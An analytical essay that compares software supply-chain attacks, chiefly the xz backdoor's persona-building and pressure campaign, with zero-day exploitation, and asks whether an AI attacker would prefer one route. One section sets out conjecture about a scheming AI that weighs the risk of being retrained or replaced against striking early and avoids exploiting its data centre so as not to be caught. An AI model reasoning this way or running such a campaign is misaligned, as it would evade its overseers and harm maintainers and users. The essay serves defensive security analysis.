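# Would an AI attacker's patience and parallelism make software supply-chain attacks its preferred route to broad access?

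## What are the two routes to broad access, and what would make one preferable?

A software supply chain consists of the people who write a program, the code they borrow, the machines that build it and the channels that distribute it. In a supply-chain attack, someone corrupts the software or its delivery upstream, and the people downstream who trust it install the attacker's code themselves. The more familiar alternative is direct exploitation, in which an attacker breaks into a machine through a flaw in software it already runs. Either method can give an attacker access to a very large number of computers. Supply-chain attacks drew wide attention in 2020, when researchers found a backdoor (a hidden means of entry) in updates to SolarWinds Orion, an IT management product, and again in 2024, when a Microsoft engineer found one in xz, a compression tool present on nearly all Linux systems.

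Whoever was behind the xz backdoor spent about two years winning the trust of the project's maintainer. An AI system can sustain that kind of effort without getting bored, and it can run many copies of itself at once. Whether those two traits would lead it to choose supply-chain attacks over direct exploitation depends on what each route requires and on the kind of attacker.

### How a program reaches its users

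A small library, invented for this example, turns a date into a phrase such as "three days ago". One person wrote it and looks after it in her spare time. As its maintainer, she has the authority to accept changes and release new versions. Strangers send her improvements, which she reads and accepts or rejects. When she makes a release, a set of automated systems called a build pipeline (programmers often say CI, for continuous integration) tests, assembles and publishes the code. The finished package goes to a package registry, a public service such as npm or PyPI from which developers install shared code. The people who run a Linux distribution such as Debian may also package her release and ship it to their users.

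Suppose a programmer publishes a library that displays dates in an easily readable form. The developers of a calendar app, a clinic's booking system and a web shop each list her library as a dependency, meaning software that their program needs to build or run. Other libraries list it too, and every program that uses those libraries also pulls in hers, even though the program's developers never chose it. After a few years, thousands of programs contain the date library, and hardly anyone who runs them has heard of it. When she releases a new version, those programs get it through routine updates.

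Real supply chains are much more complicated. In *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), Russ Cox reports that building kubelet, a component of the Kubernetes system for running applications across many servers, takes 3,289 commands and 1,581 packages, many of them from outside the Kubernetes project. Cox, who led the development of the Go programming language for more than a decade, calls this a fairly small program. Each package may come from a different person with different code review habits, and each passes through computers and services where somebody could alter it. Cox observes that most people who depend on the result ignore all this because they cannot see it.

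### Corrupting software and exploiting it

Some definitions of a supply-chain attack are broader than others. *Defending Against Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2021), a guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes an intruder who breaks into a vendor's network and tampers with the software before the vendor sends it out. This describes SolarWinds well, but it fits xz poorly because the attacker didn't have to break in. The project's maintainer handed over control. Cox's definition, "the insertion of nefarious open source code into trusted software before delivery", covers both kinds of entry but is restricted to open source. The broad sense is more useful for comparing routes if it also includes closed software.

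An attack counts as a supply-chain attack, rather than direct exploitation, only if somebody planted the flaw. In 2021 researchers found that Log4j, a free logging library for Java, would fetch and run outside code when it logged text of a certain form. On a server for the game Minecraft, a chat message was enough to trigger it. Nobody had planted the flaw, so attackers who used it were exploiting machines directly, even though the faulty code had arrived through the supply chain.

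Log4j also shows that direct exploitation can be broad, because one flaw in a common library exposes every program that contains it. But direct exploitation lacks one-to-many reach in the strict sense, which is access to many victims through a single compromise. The attacker must still break into each machine separately, and somebody may notice any of those break-ins. In a supply-chain attack, the victims' own updates deliver the malicious code.

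Some exploits use a zero-day, a flaw that attackers use before a patch is publicly available. Others use an n-day, a publicly known flaw that has a patch but remains open on machines whose owners have not updated. N-days can stay open for a long time. According to Cox, after the Log4j news, most companies took weeks or months, and some longer, to work out which of their programs contained the library and replace it.

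Supply-chain attacks have a slow form and a fast one. On the trust-building route, the attacker earns authority in a project through real contributions, usually under an invented online identity, as happened with xz. On the shortcut route, the attacker takes authority that already exists by stealing an account, buying a project, accepting a handoff or compromising a build pipeline. The SolarWinds intruders got into the company's build server. In the event-stream case of 2018, Cox recounts, the attacker asked the author of an npm package whether someone else should take over its maintenance. The package later carried hidden code that stole from bitcoin wallets in the Copay app. CISA's guide also includes a cruder trick, in which an attacker gave twelve malicious Python libraries, found by researchers in 2018, names that were close misspellings of a popular library's. That attacker had no authority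 over the real project and could reach only developers who mistyped its name.

Only the trust-building route takes years. If a faster route gives equally broad access, patience is a much smaller advantage than the xz case suggests.

### What an attacker would compare

An attacker choosing between routes has to weigh reach, labour, calendar time, the chance of success, the chance of exposure, how long the access lasts, and control over who the victims are.

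A supply-chain attack gives an attacker broad reach but less control over who is affected. CISA notes that such an attack affects all users of the corrupted software, and some of these products, such as antivirus and IT management tools, run with high privileges on every machine in a network. This is nearly ideal for an attacker who wants broad access, but one who wants a single ministry also compromises thousands of bystanders, any of whom may raise the alarm. Attackers usually deal with this by gaining access indiscriminately and then picking a few victims for further work, as the SolarWinds intruders did. The damage can also spread far beyond the intended target. In 2017, Russian hackers targeting Ukraine spread the NotPetya malware through Ukrainian tax software, and it went on to disrupt shipping, finance and healthcare around the world.

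Suppose a persona sends one good patch a fortnight for two years, and each patch takes half a day to write. The total labour is about five weeks. A machine that writes the patches could cut that labour to almost nothing, but this would not by itself shorten the two years if the maintainer needs that time to make up her mind about the persona.

Discovery matters because a hacker works through systems that belong to someone else. Maschmeyer (2022), in *Infiltrate, Exploit, Manipulate*, notes that a victim who discovers an intrusion can end it by fairly simple means, such as revoking the credentials, patching the flaw and removing the malware. If this happens before the payoff, the attacker loses all the work done so far, and that loss is greatest on the route with the longest preparation. Later discovery still ends the access, so how long access lasts depends largely on how long the intrusion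 goes unnoticed. CISA sees an advantage here for supply-chain attackers, since an intruder who loses access to a victim's network may get back in through the compromised vendor. But one alert customer can expose the vendor's problem, and the attacker could then lose access to all the customers at once.

Lennart Maschmeyer, a scholar of cyber conflict, first argued more broadly in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) that speed, intensity of effect and control trade off against one another, so a gain in one tends to reduce the others. Stuxnet, the operation that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, took two to five years to develop and still spread beyond its target. He finds that four of five major disruptive operations that Russia ran against Ukraine between 2014 and 2018 had no measurable strategic value. But strategic value is a harder test than access, because an operation can compromise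 thousands of machines without affecting the course of a war.

Timothy Neslony, a retiring US Air Force officer with two decades in offensive cyber operations, argues that the trade-off is not fixed. In *Cyber Operations Aren't Slow*, Neslony (2026) attributes it to the way US Cyber Command is organised. Its operational force numbers roughly 6,200, but by his account only dozens of people can both run operations and build their own tools on the spot, and those few already achieve speed, intensity and control together. He proposes building their methods into AI agents, which would handle reconnaissance and tool selection for everyone else. His evidence is his own career, and he is advocating a reform, but the argument is plausible for delays caused by a shortage of skilled people. It applies less to delays caused by the target. Maschmeyer expects technical flaws to take longer to exploit than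 human ones. The xz case fits that expectation poorly, because more than a year passed between the persona's first patches and its first official release.

### Two kinds of AI attacker

The phrase "AI attacker" covers two different things, and they would not weigh the seven criteria alike.

One kind of attacker is a group of people using AI, such as a state intelligence service or a criminal gang, who set the agents' aims and deadlines. CISA judges that software supply-chain attacks usually demand strong technical skill and long-term commitment. It therefore expects the more prolonged campaigns from advanced persistent threat actors, which are well-resourced groups that often work for states, and credits criminals with some of the simpler attacks. Deadlines vary widely even within one government. Neslony describes a Friday afternoon call about a kidnapped aid worker whose captors were about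 to move her, which left his team 30 minutes to find her. A persona that has spent two years winning a maintainer's trust is no use in that situation, but it might suit a service that wants standing access to a rival's networks.

People can also start again under another name if a project unmasks their persona, though exposure does set them back. Maschmeyer notes that when malware from the 2022 attack on the satellite operator Viasat spread to bystanders across Europe, the attention encouraged security firms to analyse the tools and so spoil them for later use.

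The other kind is an AI acting on aims of its own, which its developers did not intend and may not know about. *Can the AI afford to wait?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives reasons to doubt that such an AI would be especially patient. Further training could change its goal, and its developers could correct it or replace it with a newer model, any of which would be disastrous by the standard of the original goal. The AI would have to weigh how fast its goal is eroding against how fast its chances of success are improving, and it might strike early, before it was well prepared. One reader of the post doubted that an AI would have the kind of fixed goal it would rebel to protect. Another expected early systems to vary, with some acting too soon and others waiting too long, regardless of what would be rational.

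Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* adds that an early AI with hidden aims should expect more capable models to make it obsolete. The essay opens with a fictional scene in March 2028, and the successor arrives nine months later, in December. A campaign on the xz schedule would be less than half done by then. The fictional AI also finds security holes in its own data centre but leaves them alone, because none offers enough to justify the risk of getting caught. This caution makes sense because developers who catch such a model can retrain it or switch it off, leaving nobody to try again under a new name. The AI would lose little by waiting if later models happened to share its aims, but Redwood Research regards that as very uncertain.

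All of this is conjecture about AI taking power from humans, and neither piece is about software libraries. But it shows why a tireless AI isn't necessarily patient. In choosing a route, patience means being willing and able to wait for a payoff without losing much by the delay. An AI due to be replaced within the year may lose a great deal by waiting, even if the work hardly tires it.

### The claim that AI shortens the slow route

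In 2025, a FastCode essay argued that language models had changed the economics of attacks like xz. Techdirt's *Why Powerful But Hard To Detect Backdoors Could Become A Routine Problem* took up the argument and quoted it at length. According to FastCode, the "careful reputation building" that took the xz attackers three years now takes months or even weeks. The essay argues that models can write the hundreds of useful patches that make a newcomer credible, on several projects at once. They can also tailor pressure messages to each maintainer's weak points, whereas the fake accounts that pressured the xz maintainer were crude, and they can keep a persona's backstory consistent through long technical discussions. This parallelism would let an attacker target dozens of critical projects at the same time, applying lessons from each campaign to the others.

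As Techdirt quotes it, the argument is based on what the tools could do and gives no example of anyone having done it. It also treats reputation largely as a matter of output. The labour in the xz operation went into patches, and FastCode may well be right that patches now take little work. But faster patches may not persuade a maintainer to hand over release rights sooner, and a newcomer who is suddenly prolific on a dozen projects could just as easily look odd.

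Techdirt's readers were mostly unconvinced. One cited complaints from large projects such as curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, and argued that maintainers easily spot AI-written patches, so AI is better at wasting their time than at planting backdoors. If so, a persona that sends generated patches in bulk would lose the goodwill it was meant to build. Another reader doubted that a chatbot could keep up a deception for years when it could not stay consistent from one answer to the next. Someone replied that humans are not very consistent over several years either. These objections apply to the models of 2025, and better models could overcome them.

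Two other comments don't depend on model capability in the same way. One reader called the scenario a "movie-plot threat" because the people who mount such operations can afford to hire humans and could have been doing so for decades. For a rich state, then, cheap labour may change the number of campaigns more than the choice of route. Another reader wrote that teaching an AI to carry out a long insider operation "seems a lot harder than training the system to find existing bugs", and a bug-finder needs no inside access. A third reader was less sure, since an attacker can study code for as long as it likes before striking, while a defender has to catch the attack before it takes effect. Neither of the last two readers estimated the cost of either route.

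## What did the xz operation cost, and what did it achieve?

Much of the attacker's work on xz took place in public, on a mailing list, in a code repository and in bug reports. Outsiders can count the days and the patches, but they don't know how many people were involved or what they were paid, so any figure for the operation's cost is partly a guess.

### How a stranger became the maintainer

Lasse Collin had maintained xz since 2009, alone and without pay. According to Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), someone using the name Jia Tan sent a harmless patch to the project's mailing list on 29 October 2021, adding a settings file for text editors. More small patches followed, and Collin merged Jia Tan's first commit (a recorded change to a project's files) on 7 February 2022.

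Then other strangers began to complain. On 22 April "Jigar Kumar" complained that one of Jia Tan's patches was stalled, although Collin had already accepted four. On 19 May "Dennis Ens" asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of xz. Cox lists seven increasingly harsh messages from these two names over two months. Kumar told the list that Collin had lost interest and that there would be no progress until someone replaced him. Collin answered on 8 June that he hadn't lost interest, but that long-term mental health issues and some other things had limited what he could do, and that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens expressed sympathy and suggested that he hand over part of the work. On 29 June Collin wrote that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

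Most observers think the attacker invented Kumar and Ens. Cox cites the journalist Brian Krebs's observation that many of the email addresses involved appear nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data. Securelist, the security firm Kaspersky's research site, finds similar spelling and grammar mistakes in the messages of three identities, although their names suggest different origins (Singapore or Malaysia, northern Europe, and India). Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, combined the project's commits, GitHub activity and mailing list into one record. They found eight new users on the list during this phase, six of whom were active only then, but no direct link between the accounts. The evidence that the attacker invented Kumar and Ens is therefore strong but circumstantial.

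The effect of the pressure is harder to judge, but it probably hastened a decision Collin was already moving towards. Cox concludes that the pressure worked, but Collin had already written on 19 May, in reply to Ens's first and fairly mild question, that his own resources were too limited and that Jia Tan might get a bigger role. In a comment under *Backdoor in XZ Utils That Almost Happened*, an essay by the security specialist Bruce Schneier on his blog, Schneier on Security, Stéphane Bortzmeyer writes that Collin seemed glad of the offer and that the attack "was disguised as help". The complaints would not have stood out either. Andres Freund, the Microsoft engineer who later found the backdoor, says in The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Behind the Scenes of the XZ vuln* (2024) that open-source maintainers get guilt-inducing messages all the time.

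On 30 December 2022 Jia Tan merged a batch of changes directly into the repository, so the persona had commit access by then. Collin made his last release before the attack in January 2023, and Jia Tan made the next one in March. The dates in the table come from Cox, except the date of the first malicious commit, which comes from Przymus and Durieux. The day counts are calculated from these dates.

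| Date | Event | Days since first patch |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2021 | Jia Tan sends a first patch | 0 |
| 7 February 2022 | Collin merges the persona's first commit | 101 |
| 22 April 2022 | The pressure emails begin | 175 |
| 30 December 2022 | Jia Tan has commit access | 427 |
| 18 March 2023 | Jia Tan makes a first release | 505 |
| 22 January 2024 | Jia Tan makes the first malicious commit | 815 |
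| 24 February 2024 | Jia Tan publishes the first backdoored release | 848 |
| 29 March 2024 | Freund warns the public | 882 |

### The waiting and the work

The 427 days to commit access are an upper limit, because Cox can only date the first visible use of that access. According to Przymus and Durieux, the persona set up the project's GitHub repository on 12 December, so it may have had the necessary rights a few weeks earlier.

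Another 421 days passed before the backdoored release. Collin's caution cannot explain this delay, because the persona could already change the code and was making the releases from March 2023. Przymus and Durieux observe that it could change the code from 2022 but planted nothing until 2024. Some of the extra time may have gone into building the backdoor. In June 2023 another little-known account, "Hans Jansen", contributed a feature that the backdoor later relied on, though Przymus and Durieux say it remains unclear whether that patch was a genuine improvement. They also think the attacker timed the release to fall shortly before new versions of Red Hat and Debian, two widely used Linux distributions. Getting authority took only about half of the 848 days, so an attacker in a hurry, with the code ready, could perhaps have struck after 14 or 15 months.

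The amount of work is harder to judge, because counts of Jia Tan's commits measure different things. Alejandro Colomar's *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for* (2024), a post to a security mailing list, found 690 across every branch of the repository. That figure counts some patches more than once, since developers copy fixes from the main version of a program into older versions they still support. Defected's *The XZ Utils backdoor*, part of the documentation for a tool that searches commit logs for odd patterns, gives 449 or 450 in an ordinary copy of the repository, out of 2,676 in total. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (Welsh, Finnsson and colleagues, 2025) reports 697 file changes, so a commit that touched three files counts three times. It also puts Jia Tan's output across several GitHub projects at more than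 500 patches.

The best of these figures for judging effort on xz itself is about 450 commits, or roughly four a week over the 109 weeks from the first merged commit to the last backdoored release. Only eight of them, fewer than 2%, were malicious.

Many of Jia Tan's other changes took little skill. Przymus and Durieux sorted the persona's changes line by line and found more documentation and translation than source code. From the number of languages, they suspect that Jia Tan used automatic translation or copied text from other projects. Line counts can therefore overstate the work involved. Welsh and colleagues found that Jia Tan changed 132 lines per file on average, against 47 for Collin, but a random sample that Colomar drew included two updates to the Spanish translation that each changed more than 300 lines.

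The persona also did real programming. After the attack, Collin reviewed its commits and published his notes on Tukaani, his project's website. He marks most of them "OK", including a fix for a very old bug in the Windows version and a long series from the summer of 2023 that added compression options. He also lists many problems he had to clean up himself, such as a memory leak, a broken change and needlessly complicated code. He had written nearly all of the main file in a January 2024 commit that added support for RISC-V processors. Collin therefore did some of the work that made the persona look productive, and he trained it along the way.

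The persona also announced releases, answered questions and dealt with bug reports. Przymus and Durieux call it the project's de facto community manager. A commit count leaves out this work, as well as the work on the backdoor before the attacker published it, which may have been the most demanding part. Freund told NPR's *One engineer may have saved the world from a massive cyber attack* (2024) that the code was too complex for one person to have written in a few weeks.

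If one to three people worked half time for the 2.3 years before the first backdoored release, the work took about 1.2 to 3.5 person-years. At $100,000 to $250,000 per person-year, including overheads, the operation would have cost between $120,000 and $900,000. This estimate is illustrative, because every input except the 2.3 years is an assumption. The low end fits one capable programmer who handled the patches, the emails and the backdoor alone. The high end would cover a specialist to write the backdoor and somebody else to run the supporting accounts. A team that tested its work on many systems, or kept several people on the job full time, would have spent more.

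This also covers only one attempt. If the same people cultivated four other projects and failed, each success took five times as much effort. Schneier thinks it "seems impossible" that xz was the only operation of its kind. Jacob Bachmeyer (2024), replying to Colomar on the same mailing list, doubts that this group tried any other package. The work looks to him like a custom job, though neither he nor Schneier has direct evidence.

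Even $900,000 is a small sum for an intelligence service, and automation could reduce the cost. Przymus and Durieux note that the persona already used tools such as a grammar checker to find things to fix, and they expect language models to make such contributions even cheaper.

### Thirty-four days

The backdoor let anyone with the attacker's private key run any command on an affected machine without logging in. It worked through SSH, the standard service for administering servers remotely, which runs with full privileges, so the attacker could have done almost anything on the machine.

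Linux distributions take up new software at different speeds. Debian puts new packages into a version called unstable, moves them to testing if no serious problem appears, and eventually turns testing into a stable release for ordinary users. The backdoored xz entered unstable on 26 February 2024 and testing on 5 March. It also reached Rawhide (Fedora's development version) and the Fedora 40 beta. *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*, an article on the Linux news site LWN, reports that it also reached openSUSE Tumbleweed, which delivers new software continuously instead of in numbered releases.

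The attacker pushed hard to get the new version of xz into more Linux distributions. Starting on 27 February, Jia Tan emailed a Fedora developer to ask for it to be included. On 25 March, Hans Jansen reappeared to request it in Debian, and other accounts with no history supported the request. On 28 March, Jia Tan asked for it in Ubuntu, and Debian withdrew the package the same day.

The attacker spent 848 days preparing and got 34 days between release and public warning. The backdoor was in Debian testing for 23 of those days. No widely used stable release carried it, and Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used it. The possible gain was far larger. Schneier writes that xz is on hundreds of millions of computers and that the backdoor was a few weeks from reaching both Debian and Red Hat. He probably overstates how soon it would have reached Debian's stable users, since Debian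 makes a stable release only about every two years, but Fedora 40 was already in beta.

### The change that nearly closed the path

SSH does not itself use xz, so the attacker's route into it was indirect. Several distributions had modified their SSH service to tell systemd, the program that starts and stops services on most Linux systems, when it was ready. The modification brought in a library called libsystemd, which brought in xz. Distributions that had not made this change, such as Arch Linux, were never exposed in this way. While Jia Tan was publishing releases, an unrelated engineer was about to remove this route.

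On 29 February 2024, five days after the first backdoored release, a developer proposed that libsystemd stop loading xz's library. He was trimming libsystemd's dependencies and did not know about the attack. The systemd project accepted the change on 5 March. Once distributions adopted it, the backdoor would no longer have been able to reach SSH. Cox's timeline describes the weeks that followed as a race to get the backdoored xz into distributions before the change. It also reports the security researcher Kevin Beaumont's guess that the attacker had seen the change coming and sped up.

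The dates partly support that guess. The developer said he had mentioned the plan twice in late January. But Przymus and Durieux date the first malicious commit to 22 January, and Collin also dates the first preparatory commit to that month. The attacker had therefore probably decided to strike before hearing of the change, though the change may still have affected the pace. There were later signs of haste. On 4 March a memory-checking tool began to report errors on Red Hat's distributions, and on 9 March Jia Tan published a second backdoored version that fixed them.

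No defender had to suspect anything for this to happen. During an operation that lasts 28 months, other people keep changing the software it depends on, and any of those changes can accidentally ruin the operation. The section "What is patience worth to an attacker that does not tire?" returns to this risk.

### How Freund found it

Freund told the podcast that he noticed the SSH service using too much processing power before he noticed the half-second login delay that popular accounts put first. He works on PostgreSQL, a database system, and was measuring the effect of a small performance change, so he needed a machine with nothing else running. Now and then the SSH service on it used a surprising amount of processing power, though automated scanners on the internet were trying to log in no more often than usual.

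Freund ran a profiler, a tool that shows which parts of a program use the processor. It should have named the functions responsible, but it gave no name for most of the processor time. The half-second delay became useful only after this, because it told him quickly whether the strange behaviour was present in a given test. He first blamed Debian's packaging, but later found the same problem in the files that the xz project itself had published. He told Debian and other distributions privately on 28 March and issued a public warning the next day. *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024) lists the heavy processor use and the memory errors among the odd symptoms he had noticed over several weeks.

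Freund's discovery of the backdoor owed a good deal to luck. He says that on an ordinary desktop, a web browser would have hidden the signal. He had also switched off a feature that briefly speeds up the processor, which made the spikes last longer. His colleague Thomas Roccia, a security researcher, thinks most malware analysts would not have worked out what was happening. But the backdoor's own faults also made it noticeable, because it used too much processing power and caused errors in a common testing tool. A better-made backdoor might have gone unnoticed in his benchmark. One discovery is not enough to estimate how often such operations fail, because undetected ones are not counted.

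The consequences for Collin lasted months. GitHub suspended his account along with Jia Tan's and restored his on 2 April. In *xz backdoor*, Collin, writing as Larhzu (2024), set out who had controlled which parts of the project and said he would not answer reporters for the time being. He finished the first full version of his review on 29 May, the day he published clean releases. One reader of the LWN article argued that he should give up software. Others objected strongly, and Schneier says Collin is not to blame. According to Przymus and Durieux, the project is now more active than before Jia Tan arrived and has a second maintainer, a long-standing contributor.

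### Who was Jia Tan?

Nobody has publicly established who ran the persona or how many people did. Bachmeyer reports that the persona connected to a chat network through a VPN in Singapore, which is weak evidence of the user's location. Most of the other evidence comes from timestamps, and much of it has been discredited.

Each commit records the time zone set on the author's computer. Colomar found that 676 of Jia Tan's 690 commits were set to eight hours ahead of Greenwich, a zone that includes China, Taiwan and the Philippines. The other 14 were set to two or three hours ahead, depending on the season. He guessed from this pattern that Jia Tan lived in China and worked for Israel, and made those 14 commits during visits to an intelligence agency. He suggested that investigators look at flights between the two countries.

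Joey Hess (2024) replied the same day, saying that many of the odd commits had gone through Collin. Two days later Colomar withdrew the clue as "a red herring". Some of the commits had picked up Collin's timestamps when Jia Tan reorganised them, and as far as Colomar could then tell, all of the persona's own work was in the time zone eight hours ahead of UTC. Collin's notes explain two more commits, both large and dated 12 February 2024, which Colomar had suspected marked the start of the final push. Collin writes that he had asked for this work, that it was good, and that he had committed it under Jia Tan's name by agreement. The documentation for Defected, a tool that also flagged Collin as suspicious, describes the same two commits as part of a physically impossible journey from Europe to Asia.

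Bachmeyer tried to avoid the problem by ignoring the recorded time zones and looking only at the moment of each commit. About 85% fell within a five-hour window starting at noon Greenwich time, or 91% without the rush of commits in 2024. He reads this as an office day, because faking a time zone is easier than keeping false working hours for years. The window best matches office hours three hours behind Greenwich, in the Atlantic and eastern South America, but he finds that an unlikely base. In the zone that Jia Tan claimed, the window runs from eight in the evening until one in the morning. A volunteer with a day job might keep those hours, and so might someone pretending to be one. Bachmeyer called the pattern a weak indicator and said he wasn't yet sure of his analysis.

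Welsh and colleagues looked at the persona's writing on GitHub instead. They measured features such as sentence length, punctuation and tone, and had a program sort the texts into groups. The texts split most cleanly into two groups, which suggests that two people may have shared the account. This evidence is thin, because the program would produce groups even if one person had written everything, and one person's tone can change with the subject or the mood.

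Schneier calls the operation a nation-state attack, citing the years of engineering, the care taken to hide the backdoor, and its power and flexibility. LWN finds state support plausible, given the resources the work seems to have taken, but calls this speculation. Another reason to suspect a state is that the operation earned nothing for more than two years, which an intelligence service seeking lasting access can accept more easily than a gang that needs income. However, Bachmeyer points out that a competent intelligence service would have tested its code well enough to avoid getting caught in this way. And if the estimate of less than a million dollars is roughly right, a rich criminal group or a company that sells access to governments could have paid for the operation.

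LWN also discusses why attempts like this have been so rare, or at least so rarely discovered. It tentatively suggests that skilled attackers could always exploit an existing flaw in the software instead, with less risk of exposure. If so, whoever was behind Jia Tan may have turned to a slow and risky plan because such flaws had become harder to find. LWN admits that this may be wishful thinking.

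## What does a zero-day offer instead, and is AI making it cheaper?

An attacker who does not want to spend two years winning over a maintainer can look for an existing flaw in the software instead. The search is private and needs nobody's agreement, but the result is less certain because a flaw can stop being useful without warning.

### From discovery to patch

A zero-day starts as an ordinary bug. Someone finds it, realises an outsider could use it, and writes an exploit, the code that turns the flaw into access. Many bugs never give access, because they only crash the program or because other protections block the exploit. If the exploit works, the attacker can use it until a victim, a security firm or the software's maker notices. The maker then publishes a patch, and the flaw becomes an n-day that anyone can learn about.

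A flaw that nobody uses can survive for decades. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one that remained for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, until an AI model from Anthropic found it. Such cases are a poor guide to the typical lifespan, since a bug fixed in its first month attracts no attention. Attackers who use a flaw heavily shorten its life, because each break-in risks revealing it.

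An attacker can also lose a flaw without using it. The software's maker may rewrite the faulty code for unrelated reasons, or someone else may find the same bug. VulnCheck, a firm that tracks software flaws, notes that the longer a finder waits to report a flaw, the more likely it is that someone else has already found it. That risk must also grow for an attacker who keeps a flaw in reserve.

Another attacker may also find the same flaw and, by using it carelessly, reveal it to defenders and spoil it for both. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's review of the previous year's zero-days, describes a flaw that a Russian criminal group used to spread malware in July 2025. Other attackers were exploiting it in the same period, probably including a group that also does espionage. They may have found it separately or bought it from the same seller. The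 xz backdoor was better protected against this, because another attacker who found it could not have used it without the private key.

### What attackers used in 2025

Google counted 90 zero-days exploited in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023. These counts include only flaws that were detected and disclosed, and they don't measure the number of victims.

Of the 90 zero-days, 43 were in enterprise products (software and equipment that organisations buy), and 21 of those were in security and networking products. Many such products are edge devices, such as routers and firewalls, which sit where an organisation's network meets the internet. Most edge devices can't run the monitoring software that companies install on ordinary computers, so an intruder can stay on them unnoticed for a long time. Just over half of the zero-days that Google attributed to state espionage groups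 were in edge devices and security appliances. Google found 14 edge-device zero-days in total, but thinks this is an undercount because attacks are hard to detect without monitoring software.

The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026) reports that Google attributed 42 of the 90: 18 to commercial surveillance vendors, which sell spyware mostly to governments, 15 to state espionage groups, and nine to financially motivated criminals. The spyware vendors mainly attacked phones and browsers, which suits customers who want to watch particular people. The enterprise flaws are more useful to an attacker who wants broad access.

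Direct exploitation can also involve slow preparation. In a 2025 campaign that Google links to China, intruders stole intellectual property from technology companies, possibly including source code. Charrier and colleagues suggest that the thieves could use it to find new flaws in those companies' products and then attack their customers. A patient attacker could therefore spend its time looking for flaws instead of building a persona.

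### One flaw, many companies

Large organisations use Oracle's E-Business Suite to run finance, purchasing and other business functions. *Oracle E-Business Suite Zero-Day Exploited in Widespread Extortion Campaign* (Ukhanov, Stark and colleagues, 2025) traces a campaign against the suite's users, with suspicious activity from 10 July 2025 and exploitation from 9 August. On 29 September the attackers began emailing executives, saying they had stolen company data and asking for payment to keep it private. Oracle issued an emergency patch on 4 October and another on 11 October.

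The attackers therefore had at least 56 days between the first known exploitation and the first emergency patch. Most victims seem to have been unaware of the attack for 51 of those days, until the attackers revealed it by demanding money. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, told The Hacker News (2025) that the campaign had affected dozens of organisations and that some earlier campaigns under the same criminal brand, Cl0p, had hundreds of victims. The Record reported that the extortion emails went to hundreds of organisations, but receiving one does not prove a theft.

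One flaw was enough because the servers that ran the software also held the valuable data. The attackers didn't need to move through each company's network, which takes time and risks detection. Attackers using the Cl0p brand had done the same with four file-transfer products since late 2020, and Ukhanov and colleagues expect them to keep spending money on zero-days in similar software.

This is broad access, though not strictly one-to-many, and it was limited to organisations that used one company's product. The xz backdoor could eventually have reached far more machines, but it has no known victims.

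The security firm CrowdStrike could not rule out that several groups had exploited the Oracle flaw too. On 3 October, the day before the emergency patch, somebody leaked an exploit for the software in a Telegram group.

### What brokers pay, and for what

An attacker can also buy an exploit. Brokers buy exploits from researchers and, according to SecurityWeek, typically resell them to government agencies or private organisations without telling the software's maker. In a 2024 statement quoted by Security Affairs, the broker Crowdfense announced payouts of $10,000 to $9 million per successful submission. SC Magazine reports that Crowdfense offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone exploits, up to $5 million for Android, up to $3.5 million for Safari and up to $3 million for Chrome. Operation Zero, a Russian broker that says its end user is a non-NATO country, raised its top offer for phone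 exploits from $200,000 to $20 million.

The top offers have risen a good deal. In 2019, the broker Zerodium was offering up to $2.5 million for an Android exploit, according to *Android exploits commanding higher price than ever before* (2019), a memo from CERT-EU, the EU institutions' computer emergency team. The memo suggests that better Android security may have pushed the price up. If so, the rise since 2019 is a sign that phones have become harder to break into.

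These figures are advertised maximums, and the actual deals are secret. The highest offers are for full chains, which combine several flaws to get through all of a phone's defences. Crowdfense wants capabilities that are exclusive and previously unreported, so part of the price is for being the only one who has the exploit. None of the product prices above is for the kind of server software the Cl0p attackers exploited, and exploits for that may be much cheaper.

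The previous section estimated that the xz operation cost $120,000 to $900,000, which is less than most of the phone and browser offers, but the figures aren't directly comparable. The xz estimate covers only labour, whereas a broker's offer is a market price that includes the seller's profit and reflects how much governments want to get into phones. A broker's customer also gets an exploit that works immediately, while the people behind Jia Tan waited 848 days to publish their backdoor.

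The biggest difference is who pays for failed attempts. Crowdfense pays only for a successful submission, so the researcher bears the cost of every search that finds nothing. A group that builds personas pays for its own failures. Nobody outside such groups knows the real success rate, but if only one attempt in five succeeded, each success would cost between $600,000 and $4.5 million, well within the range of the brokers' offers.

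For a group that can find software flaws itself, the cost of the search is the better comparison, and AI has changed that cost sharply.

### What a search costs now

Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose language model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and at first released only to selected companies and open-source developers. Carlini and colleagues tested it by having many copies search the same program for flaws, each starting in a different part of the code. After an initial request, the copies found almost all of the flaws without human help. Anthropic calls these flaws zero-days because nobody knew of them before, but they don't meet the definition used here because no attacker had exploited them.

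About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and turned up the 27-year-old flaw along with several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be, so the total is the fairer figure. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video, cost roughly $10,000. The estimated cost of the xz attack would cover between 6 and 45 searches the size of the OpenBSD one.

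Finding a flaw doesn't guarantee access. The old OpenBSD flaw lets an outsider crash a machine but not enter it, and Carlini and colleagues doubt that anyone could easily turn the main FFmpeg flaw they describe into a working exploit. The model did write exploits for other flaws. One gave an outsider full control of a FreeBSD server without a login. Another, built from a known Linux flaw, took half a day and cost under $1,000, but it only helps someone who already has limited access to the machine.

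| Figure | Amount | What it pays for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| xz operation (illustrative estimate) | $120,000–$900,000 | Labour for one successful attempt | Failed attempts |
| Crowdfense offers, 2024 | $10,000–$9 million | An exclusive, working exploit | Resale margin and the attack itself |
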